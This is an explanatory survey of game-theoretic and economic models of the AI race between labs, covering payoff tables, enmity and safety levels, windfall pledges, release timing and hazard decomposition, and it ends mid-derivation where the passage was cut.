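# Models of the AI race: single labs, organisational incentives and systemic pressure

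## The three levels, and what it means to blame one of them

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable AI systems first. Much of the reward goes to whoever leads. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) list rewards such as market share, access to the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards, and they argue that firms chasing these rewards cut safety testing to keep up. Researchers have built many models of this process, most of them with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the models are built on the premise that haste is dangerous, but they differ over what causes it.

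One way to tell the levels apart is to ask whether the danger would fall if one lab slowed down. Suppose there are two labs, meaning companies or teams that develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Each can race, developing at full speed, or pace, holding capability back to the rate at which safety advances. Together they create a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Suppose a racing lab adds 2 percentage points a year to the hazard and a pacing lab adds half a point (these numbers are invented). If the hazard $h$ is constant, the probability of catastrophe over $T$ years is $1 - e^{-hT}$. When both labs race, $h$ is 0.04 and the risk over ten years is 33%.

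If one lab paces for the whole decade while the other carries on as before, the hazard drops to 2.5% a year and the ten-year risk to 22%, so the danger falls by a third. This is an answer at the lab level because it concerns a single lab's choice about speed and safety, with everything around that lab taken as given.

Anyone who knows the company from inside may doubt that it would keep up the slowdown "for the whole decade". Its investors want growth, its bonuses reward launches, and its researchers can leave for the rival. If management abandons the slowdown after one year, the hazard is 2.5% for that year and 4% for each of the other nine. The risk over the decade is then 32%, and the slowdown has lowered it by only one percentage point. These doubts belong to the organisational level, which covers whatever inside a lab shapes its choice: investors, pay, staff, board and written policies.

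The rival might also change its pace in response. It might speed up to take the customers that the slower lab gives up. If it then contributes 3.5 percentage points of hazard a year, the total is back at 4% and the slowdown has achieved nothing; beyond that, the slowdown has increased the risk. Or the rival might have been racing only because it feared losing, and slow down too. The hazard would then be 1% a year and the ten-year risk about 10%. Which of these happens depends largely on the systemic level, meaning the conditions no single lab sets: the number of rivals, the size of the prize, the risk they share, the law, and rivalry between states.

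The four estimates for the same decision, 22%, 32%, 33% and 10%, are all calculated correctly. They differ because each calculation allows different factors to vary.

### What a model holds fixed

To call something a cause is roughly to claim that it could have been different and that the result would then have changed. So a modeller who holds something fixed has ruled it out as a cause before starting, however much it matters in the world.

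For example, *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a recent model of national competition, diagrams how a country turns resources into AI power. Its micro, meso and macro levels are server cabinets, data centres and national totals. Chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers feed the total, and an adversary tries to cut off the supply. The diagram includes no decisions by labs, so the leverage points it identifies are those same inputs. This is a reasonable way to study supply, but it is no evidence that labs' decisions are unimportant, because the model leaves them out. Likewise, a journalist's account of one reckless chief executive that treats rivals as background is no evidence that competition is unimportant.

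Better evidence comes from comparisons where one level varies and the others stay roughly the same. Grey and Segerie use the drug industry as an example. Drug companies compete hard and lose money with every month of delay, yet they seldom race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse approval, courts can award damages, and doctors prefer medicines with a track record. The competition is similar to that in AI but the rules differ, which points to the systemic level. It is unclear how strongly, because safety is also much easier to define and test for a drug than for a general-purpose AI system.

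### Two labs, one table

Drug regulation corrects, among other things, an externality, which is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. The hazard externality is the part of the danger a lab adds that falls on others, so the lab leaves it out of its calculations. Suppose racing earns a lab's owners an extra $1 billion a year and adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly hazard. A catastrophe would cost the owners $20 billion and everyone else $2 trillion. The owners' expected loss is 0.015 × $20 billion, or $0.3 billion a year, so racing is profitable for them. The expected loss to everyone else is $30 billion a year, which the owners don't count. If the law made the owners liable for just 3% of that outside loss, they would do better to pace, provided someone could still collect the money after a catastrophe.

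A lab also has to consider what the other lab will do, and this is usually modelled with a payoff table. The players are labs A and B. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better by one point whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both labs to race. Neither lab has to be reckless or badly informed for this to happen. Grey and Segerie describe the same result, in which every company invests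 less in safety than it would like and their relative positions stay about where they were.

The table also shows an externality. When A switches from pacing to racing while B keeps pacing, A gains 1 and B loses 3. B's loss combines extra danger with the lost lead, and a single payoff number doesn't show how much comes from each.

Changing one payoff turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a lab that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the danger outweighs the head start. If B paces, A now does better to pace (3 against 2). If B races, A still does better to race (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one with both labs pacing and one with both racing, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will pace with probability $p$, pacing is worth $3p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1 - p)$, or $1 + p$. Pacing is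 better when $p$ is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives $3p$ for pacing and $1 + 3p$ for racing, so racing is better however much A trusts B to pace.

The assurance game becomes more like the dilemma as the payoff from racing alone rises. If that payoff is 2.9, both labs pacing is still an equilibrium, but A will pace only if it is at least about 91% sure that B will too.

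*Man, the State, and War* (Waltz, 1959), a study of what political thinkers have thought causes war, retells a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau that has this structure. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag. A hare comes within reach, one man grabs it, and the stag escapes. Waltz adds that the man may know cooperation serves him better in the long run, but he also knows that if he lets the hare go, his neighbour may chase it. It is also harder to be sure of four other hunters than of one. If the men act independently, a single defector spoils the hunt, and the payoffs are otherwise those of the assurance game, each man must be about 84% sure of each of the others before it is worth staying at his post.

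An observer who sees two labs racing cannot tell from that alone whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but the right policy depends on which it is. In an assurance game, good evidence that its rival is pacing itself can be enough to get a lab to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence makes no difference, so someone has to change the payoffs, for instance through a speed limit that binds every lab.

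### The but-for test

People who blame or excuse a lab usually rely on some version of the but-for test from law. Under this test, a factor is not a cause if the outcome would have occurred without it.

The but-for test runs into trouble when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose labs A and B would each certainly build some dangerous system, whatever the other did. Removing either lab would not prevent the system, so by the but-for test neither caused it, yet if both had been absent it would not exist. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A lab that says "If we don't build it, someone else will" is applying the but-for test to itself, and two labs can both say this truthfully even though the system exists because of them.

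The problem is less severe when each lab's success is only probable, but it remains. If the two labs each have an independent 90% chance of building the system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. Removing either lab lowers that chance to 90%, and removing both lowers it to zero. The test therefore attributes 9 points to each lab and leaves 81 points attributed to neither lab alone. If the labs are instead removed one after the other, the first gets 9 points of credit and the second gets 90, so each lab's credit depends on the order of removal.

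In real cases, the excuse is often weaker than it sounds. B might have needed another eight months. A's absence would then have delayed the outcome even if it didn't prevent it, and eight months of safety research could be very valuable. B might also have been racing only because A was, as in the bad equilibrium of the assurance game, and then neither would have raced without A. Anyone who applies the test has to decide whether to hold B's behaviour fixed or let it change in A's absence, which is the same choice as the one between the lab level and the systemic level.

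### The older argument about war

Scholars of international relations had this argument decades earlier. Waltz sorted explanations of war by whether they put the main cause within man, within the structure of the separate states, or within the state system. He first called these "levels of analysis", but in a 2001 preface he recalls that his wife persuaded him to say "images" instead, because "levels" makes the choice look like a matter of whim. His scheme fits labs only loosely. People, states and the state system are three different things, one inside another, whereas the lab and organisational levels both describe the same company, viewed from outside as a single decision-maker or from within.

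His argument against explaining war by human nature also applies to AI labs. Human nature may have caused the war of 1914, but then it also caused the peace of 1910, and because it hadn't changed in between, it can't explain why peace gave way to war. Similarly, if a lab's wish to win was equally strong before and during the slowdowns of 2026, it doesn't explain why the slowdowns came when they did.

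The test is harder to apply than it looks, though. Rolf (2025), in *What's wrong with these pictures*, points out that Waltz later used it the other way round. In 1959 Waltz argued that agency was constant and so could not explain the variation between war and peace. In a later book, agency varied and so could not explain why war keeps recurring. Rolf calls the contradiction fatal, but it may not be, since "agency" can mean either a fixed human nature or particular leaders who come and go. One can consistently rule out human nature as a cause of change and particular leaders as a cause of persistence. Still, the criticism shows that the test's result depends heavily on how a cause is described. "The wish to win" hardly varies from lab to lab, while "how this chief executive weighs risk" varies a lot, so an analyst who chooses one phrase over the other has partly decided whether the lab level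 will count.

Waltz attributed war only partly to the system. He separated the immediate causes of a particular war, the acts and motives behind it, from a permissive cause, the absence of anything to prevent it. Similarly, wanting money does not make someone rob a bank, but there would be more robberies if policing were weaker. On this view, the lack of a common rule leaves labs that want to race free to do so and gives the others a reason to worry, but it does not make any lab race.

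He drew two warnings from this. If several causes produce an effect, removing one may not end it. Working on one cause while neglecting the rest can also make things worse. His example is Hitler, who grew more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace. This one contested case shows that restraint can backfire in practice as well as in the algebra, though it can't show how often. It corresponds to the rival in the opening example who speeds up past 3.5 points.

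Two years later, *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (Singer, 1961) described how each choice distorts the analysis. People who study the whole system tend to exaggerate its influence on its members and to treat them as alike, as if they were billiard balls. The payoff table above does this, since it makes A and B interchangeable and leaves out what happens inside them. People who study single states exaggerate the differences between them, and tend to see virtues in their own country and vices in its adversary. Staff at a lab could plausibly see their own lab and its rivals the same way.

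Singer also argued that findings from two levels cannot simply be added together. One system-level claim is that a system tends to split into two camps when its two strongest members are in conflict. A related state-level claim is that a strong state in conflict with a near-equal presses its weaker neighbours to join it. Both concern the same events, but each needs its own evidence. Getting from one to the other also takes a further argument, which Singer called translation, because the neighbours might instead play the two sides off against each other.

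People can make this mistake in both directions when reasoning about the AI race. Evidence that labs with independent boards release their systems later would not show that adding such a board to one more lab slows the industry, because customers and investors may move to a lab without one. Nor would it show that adding one to every lab achieves only the same small delay each time, because there would then be no faster lab to move to. In the other direction, even if the prisoner's dilemma is the right model of the industry, that does not establish that a given lab races because of its rivals. Its founders might have gone at full speed without any rivals, and finding that out requires looking inside the company.

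## One-off races: how rivals, resources and hostility set a lab's safety

Treating each lab as a single decision-maker that chooses only once makes it easier to see how rivals affect its safety. Each lab picks a level of caution, one lab finishes first, and its AI either works or causes a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out a short model of this kind in *Racing to the precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several later authors have extended or disputed the model.

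### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Losing teams cause no disasters because they never finish building their AI.

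A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity, meaning how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, $\mu$, represents how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Giving up all safety adds one point to a team's score. That point rarely changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 5, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on which teams are willing to cut safety.

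Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the strongest team leads the second by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can win only by going below $s - \Delta$. It has no reason to go further than it must, so it would win with safety just under $s - \Delta$, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. So it holds back as long as

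$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing the race, so its safety is $\Delta/e$, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team could win by dropping its own safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). At an enmity of 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. For a given enmity, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the top two teams, however capable they both are. If the gap is 0.01, even a mild enmity of 0.1 brings safety down to 0.1.

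If both teams choose their safety levels at the same moment, the leader's can fall below $\Delta/e$. A losing team suffers no harm from its own carelessness, so it can choose a very low safety level and force the leader to lower its safety too. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, any safety level between 0.2 and 0.4 for the leader is an equilibrium. The formula gives the safest of these, 0.4. In all the others, the second team would regret winning at the safety level it has chosen.

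### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race when no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety, $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $(1-e)s$, so the expected gain from the cut is $es\varepsilon/\mu$. But the cut also makes the team less safe by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and loss are equal at $s = \mu/(en)$, again with a ceiling of 1.

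If each team knows only its own capability $c$, it chooses a safety level of $c/(1 + e(n-1))$, capped at 1, where $n$ is the number of teams and $e$ is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take bigger risks. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.4.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster. These figures come from putting an enmity of 0.5 into the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive:

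| What each team knows | $\mu$ = 1, two teams | $\mu$ = 1, five teams | $\mu$ = 5, two teams | $\mu$ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In every column, teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength are safest on average, because they have less reason to take risks than a team that knows it is weak or a leader that knows its rival is close behind. A particular race can still go the other way. With five teams, $\mu$ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, teams that know nothing all choose a safety of 0.4. There is a 33% chance that the gap between the top two teams is above 0.2, and a leader that knows about such a gap has room to choose a safety above 0.4.

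In 2013, *Racing to the Precipice* described AI research as close to the top row, because teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. Public benchmark rankings have presumably moved labs some way towards the bottom row since then, although labs still have to guess at rivals' unreleased systems.

Adding teams raises the risk in most of the table. The exception is the middle row at $\mu$ = 5, where teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, so a dangerous winner requires every team to be weak, which becomes less likely as the field grows. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless conclude that encouraging teams to merge would be the most helpful way to influence the number of teams.

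*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a different kind of disaster and gets a different result. A race between two players is usually the most dangerous, and further rivals make the players more careful. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology, and fewer restrictions give it a better chance of winning. But if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, regardless of who was going to win.

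The two models give different results because they differ on when cutting corners harms a lab. In the no-information race above, it harms a team only if that team wins, so as the field grows, the expected harm shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ while the gain stays the same. In Polborn's model, it endangers the player whether or not it wins, so the expected harm hardly shrinks. The gain shrinks instead, because a small edge is less likely to decide the result in a large field. For $N$ equal rivals, the gain is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$, which is 0.25 for two rivals and 0.16 for five.

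Polborn notes that his result needs the prize to be fairly small, and his equilibrium condition shows how small. Let $\pi$ be the value of winning rather than losing, divided by the value of losing rather than suffering the catastrophe. The pull towards recklessness is then proportional to

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\pi}{N(N+\pi)}.$$

This is greater for two rivals than for three only if $\pi$ is below 1. In the earlier model's terms, $\pi$ is $e/(1-e)$, so two is the worst number of rivals only when enmity, $e$, is below 0.5.

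Whether merging labs would reduce the danger therefore depends partly on whether a lab that comes second can still cause a catastrophe. The second lab can't do so if the first powerful AI ends the race at once. But if runners-up keep training and releasing powerful systems, as they do today, Polborn's assumption seems more realistic, and going from five labs to two could do harm.

### A leader that would rather lose

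Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention letting it vary between teams only as a possible refinement. The calculations below add that refinement, which takes little algebra. They are not in the paper, but readers can check them against the derivation above.

Whether the second team holds back depends on its own enmity, not the leader's. With a lead of 0.2 and a rival of enmity 1, the leader's safety is therefore 0.2 however little it minds losing. Even a leader with enmity 0, which would be just as happy to see its rival succeed, runs an 80% risk of disaster. The rival has taken no precautions, so if the leader were any more careful, the rival would win and disaster would be certain. If the leader's enmity is 1 and the rival's is 0.25, the same lead gives a safety of 0.8. Persuading the leader to care less about winning therefore doesn't improve safety here, but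 persuading the rival to care less improves it a lot.

Polborn reaches a similar result in a different way. In his model, players may value victory differently, but in equilibrium they all choose the same level of restriction, and whether that level can last depends only on the most reckless player. A careful player that sees a reckless one gains nothing from restraint, because the reckless one has already created the risk. His historical example is the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of this, which is an enmity of 0 in the model. Later he was willing to go ahead if the odds were below about three in a million. In Polborn's model, neither attitude would have made the world safer if the German team had cared enough about winning.

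So far, this result supports a systemic explanation about as strongly as a model can, because the lab's own attitude has no effect on what it does. But the result depends on the leader being free to change its mind.

Suppose the leader can publicly commit to full safety before the race. The rival with enmity 1 then wins by choosing a safety level just below 0.8, as it has no reason to go lower. The leader's payoff is 0.8 × (1 − $e_L$), where $e_L$ is its own enmity, compared with 0.2 if it had raced, so it does better by committing whenever $e_L$ is below 0.75. Committing cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to about 20%. The leader's enmity, which made no difference before, now determines whether it commits.

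Good intentions alone would not get the leader there. If the rival settled at just under 0.8, a leader that had not bound itself could win by dropping slightly below full safety. Even at enmity 0 it would want to do so, because its own victory would be almost perfectly safe, and so safer than the rival's. The rival can foresee this, so it cuts safety further, the leader follows, and they end up back at 0 and 0.2.

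The reversal can also happen when the labs share an enmity $e$. The leader then does better by binding itself than by racing if $(1-e)(1-\Delta)$ is greater than $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader gets 0.45 by binding itself and 0.2 by racing. The lead has to be small, though. With a lead of 0.2, the two options are equal at a shared enmity of 0.5, and racing is better at any other.

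If the leader binds itself to its promise but the rival suspects a bluff and keeps its own safety at zero, the rival wins and disaster follows. With a lead of 0.2, a leader of enmity 0.5 and a rival of enmity 1, binding is worth 0.4 if the rival believes it and nothing otherwise, so the leader should do it only if the chance of being believed is above one half. The rival also has to know the size of the lead, because if it is unsure, it will probably cut safety more than it needs to. Whether a company can bind itself depends on its owners, staff and legal form, which are not in the model.

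A promise about money can work where a promise about safety would not. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the same race a pledge by every firm to give away a share $\tau$ of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. If $d$ is how bad a firm finds the donation compared with a disaster, on the same scale as enmity, the race proceeds as if enmity were

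$$e \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

In the earlier hard case, the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 1 on both sides. If $d$ is 0.4, a pledge of 87% lowers the effective enmity to 0.2, which is low enough for the leader to be completely safe. The leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.65 and the second team's from zero to about 0.52, so both have reason to sign. Bova and colleagues find that firms want to join most often when the race is most dangerous, and that they seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

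The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm is bound alone. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that has just won the race to transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

### Dividing scarce resources between speed and safety

In the models so far, the only downside of safety is that a lab loses some of its competitive edge. In real labs, safety also uses researchers and computing power that could have helped the lab get ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from this trade-off. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks), while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows AGI's arrival.

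In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms (fragmentation), each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in doom. A simple contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, shows part of the reason. Going 1% faster does nothing for a monopolist's chance of winning, but it raises a firm's chance by about 0.5% against one equal rival and by about 0.8% against four.

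Polborn, an author of both papers, had concluded the opposite a year earlier, that having more than two rivals makes the race less reckless. In the earlier model, restraint used no resources, and the most reckless firm set the risk for everyone. Claims about how competition affects AI safety that rely on either result should state its assumptions.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms still race, although achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it. Below that size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

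An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI without doom is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 50 if doom occurs, whether or not it took part, and the probability of doom is 20%. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, so a firm that could decide for the whole industry would choose not to build it. Now suppose four firms are already racing. A fifth firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −0.2 × 50, or −10. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 − 10, or −8.4. Joining is better, and remains better if the extra competition raises the probability of doom, as long as that probability stays below about 23%. With these payoffs, achieving AGI stops being worthwhile when the probability of doom passes about 17%, so the critical market size is the number of firms at which competition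 raises the probability above that level.

Dziuda describes much the same reasoning in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending heavily to build it, though it can't show that any particular one of them reasons this way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a comparable result, treating deployment as an investment that a firm can make now or later. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

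More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical market size, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. Above that size, more resources make AGI more dangerous.

The reason may be timing. When AGI is worth having, firms spend on speed partly to get it earlier. A well-resourced firm expects it soon anyway, so its next dollar would bring AGI forward only slightly and is better spent on safety. When AGI is worth less than nothing, firms spend less on speed because they want to delay it. That restraint weakens if the industry has so many resources that AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does. This explanation is an intuition, not a proof.

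The reversal complicates policies that limit computing power. A limit would delay AGI whatever the industry's size, but below the critical size it could also leave firms spending too little on safety. Dziuda suggests keeping the number of competitors down while supporting the firms that remain. But nobody can observe whether the industry is above or below the critical size. That depends on the probability of doom and on how bad firms think doom would be for them, and informed people disagree greatly about at least the probability.

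Two other policy results concern commitment. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can benefit. A government project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private firms, even though it adds another competitor. The first result agrees with the calculation in the previous section, where the leader's binding promise raised its rival's safety from zero to about 0.8. In both cases the rival was going fast largely because it expected the other to. A rival that speeds up to take the slower lab's customers, like the one in the opening example, would need a different model.

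By the same logic, firms have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a shared rule on speed frees each firm from the pressure to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita therefore warns against treating every such request as public-spirited restraint.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

A lab that delays may also learn more about whether its product is safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI product now or later. Each product is unsafe with probability $\lambda$. A safe product earns a sole seller a profit of 1 per period, and an unsafe one causes an accident that costs the firm $L$ in liability. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that waits can run tests, which catch an unsafe product with probability $\beta$ and never flag a safe one.

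A firm that releases a safe product first keeps a share $k$ of the market, more than half, when the other firm enters. Because AI developers build on similar methods, the two firms' products tend to be safe or unsafe together, with correlation $\rho$.

Suppose the tests are perfect. Early release then teaches a firm nothing that it couldn't have learned by waiting, and if $\lambda$ is high enough the firm expects to lose money in the first period. The two firms would jointly earn most if both waited. Whether they do depends on $k$. The payoffs below use the formulas in the paper, with $\lambda$ = 0.52, $\rho$ = 0.5, $L$ = 1 and both periods counting equally:

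| Share kept by the first mover | Both wait | Both release early | Releases alone | Waits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.298 | 0.267 |
| 70% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.333 | 0.231 |

The top row is the assurance game. A firm that expects its rival to wait does best to wait (0.302 against 0.298), and one that expects an early release does best to release early too (0.282 against 0.267). Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium, in which both release early, a race driven by fear of missing out. The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release early whatever they expect. A change of ten percentage points in market share is enough to turn one game into the other, which also changes the kind of policy that could work.

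Correlation between the two products' safety can also produce the prisoner's dilemma. If the products are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, even a 60% share produces it. A head start is most valuable when the rival's product will also turn out to be safe, because only then does the rival compete for the market. This happens more often when the technologies are more alike.

When tests are poor, firms can instead hold back too much. Suppose the products are perfectly correlated, so that one firm's release reveals whether the other's product is safe. Let $\lambda$ be 0.6, let tests catch three unsafe products in four, and let the first mover keep 60%. A firm that releases alone expects 0.04, while the firm that watches expects 0.16. If both wait and rely on their tests, each expects about 0.07. Neither firm wants to go first, even though the two would earn more in total if one of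 them did (0.20 against 0.14). As the probability that a product is unsafe rises, the industry tends to move from racing, to holding back too much, to a point where not releasing early is best for the firms both individually and jointly.

"Too much" means too much for the firms' profits. Outsiders may judge differently because a firm's liability may cover only part of the harm. If an accident does harm $D$ to society and a safe product gives consumers a benefit $C$, both measured in multiples of the firm's profit, the firm's interests match society's when its liability is $D/(1+C)$. For example, if an accident does harm worth 100 times the firm's profit and consumers gain 4 times that profit, the right liability is 20 times the profit. When the harm is very large, society usually does best if neither firm releases early, so each firm's reluctance to go first is useful.

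The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. This is reasonable for a product that gives bad medical advice or leaks data. It fails for the disasters in the other models, because if a rival's mistake destroys everything, nobody is left to learn from it. Waiting to see what happens to rivals can therefore slow the release of products that cause recoverable accidents. It may also slow the release of more dangerous systems if smaller accidents give warning of larger ones, but it does not protect against a catastrophe that comes without warning.

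### Time and the people inside

All of these models leave out most of what happens during a race. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams lowering their safety a little at a time in response to each other, but they calculate only where the process ends. Choi and colleagues allow a second move, and then the game ends. No lab in these models can slow down for three months, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. The models also leave out how long a rival would take to notice a secret change of pace, which any lab thinking of slowing down would want to know.

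The models also give each lab a single set of preferences, though the people who run it may disagree. Suppose a lab with a lead of 0.2 faces a rival with an enmity of 1. The lab's chief executive has an enmity of 0.3, and its largest investor has one of 0.9. The chief executive would rather bind the lab to full safety and let the rival win, which is worth 0.56 to her, than race, which is worth 0.2. Letting the rival win is worth only 0.08 to the investor, who would rather race despite an 80% risk of disaster. The model can't predict what the lab will do unless we specify which of them decides.

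## Dividing the cause between the prize and the shared danger

A racing lab has two reasons to go faster than is best for the industry as a whole. Finishing early improves its chance of winning the prize, and much of the danger it adds falls on others. The one-off models include one or both reasons but do not measure how much risk each causes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a race with both, removes each in turn, and measures how much the probability of catastrophe falls.

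In the main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one speed limit for every lab, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. The paper tries to divide this difference in risk, 69 percentage points, between the prize and the shared danger.

### The labs' choice and payoff

The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. The figures for its length and danger come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation published in August 2026.

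Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab chooses a fixed share of it for capability research, 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months, because quadrupling research compute just doubles the pace and because a slower lab reaches the later work when it has more compute.

The hazard has two parts. One builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and the other with every gain in capability. Both rise steeply as models improve, so three quarters of the danger comes in about the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it cuts all later hazard by about 64%. Going slower gives safety research more time before the dangerous stage but also adds months of exposure.

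Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, which is about 1.39 for a 75% risk. With $N$ labs, each contributes one $N$th of the total, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them own. A lab's payoff is

$$U = e^{-H}\,e^{-rT}\,(B + p\,\Pi).$$

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs. The second discounts the payoff at a rate $r$ of 0.25% a month over the time $T$ the lab takes to finish. $B$ is what the lab is worth if it finishes without winning, $\Pi$ is the extra value of commercial leadership, and $p$ is the lab's chance of getting it. In the main scenario, $\Pi$ is three times $B$.

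A contest over finishing dates determines $p$. For lab $n$,

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much a head start counts. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. If every lab finishes a month earlier, nobody's chance changes.

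### Three hurdles for a month's delay

The paper's central quantity is the value of a month, $V$, the cumulative hazard avoided per month of delay. It equals $H'(x)/\tau(x)$, where $x$ is the research share, $H'(x)$ is the hazard that a small increase in the share adds, and $\tau(x)$ is the time it saves. When all three labs put half their compute into research, $V$ is 8.3% a month. If they all took one month longer, cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083 and the risk would fall from 75% to about 73%. At slower speeds $V$ is lower, because safety research has already removed most of the hazard.

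A common rule delays every lab together. One of them still wins the prize, so the industry as a whole doesn't lose it by waiting. A month's delay reduces cumulative hazard by $V$ but loses 0.25% to discounting, so further delay is worthwhile to the labs jointly as long as $V$ is at least 0.25%.

If one of the three labs delays alone, only its own third of the hazard changes, so the total falls by $V/3$. This also makes its rivals' stakes safer, but the lab doesn't count that benefit (the hazard externality). Even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, the lab would still lose 0.25% to discounting by delaying a month. It would accept the delay only if $V/3$ were at least 0.25%, so its hurdle for $V$ is 0.75%.

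The contest adds another cost. A month's delay lowers the lab's chance of winning by $\kappa p(1-p)$, which is 1.67 percentage points when $p$ is one third. The prize is worth $3B$, so the expected loss is $0.05B$. The lab's whole stake is worth $2B$ on average ($B$ plus a third of $3B$), so this is a loss of 2.5%. With discounting, the month costs 2.75%. The lab accepts it only if $V/3$ is at least that much, which puts the racing hurdle at 8.25%, or 8.3% as the paper rounds it. For any number of labs,

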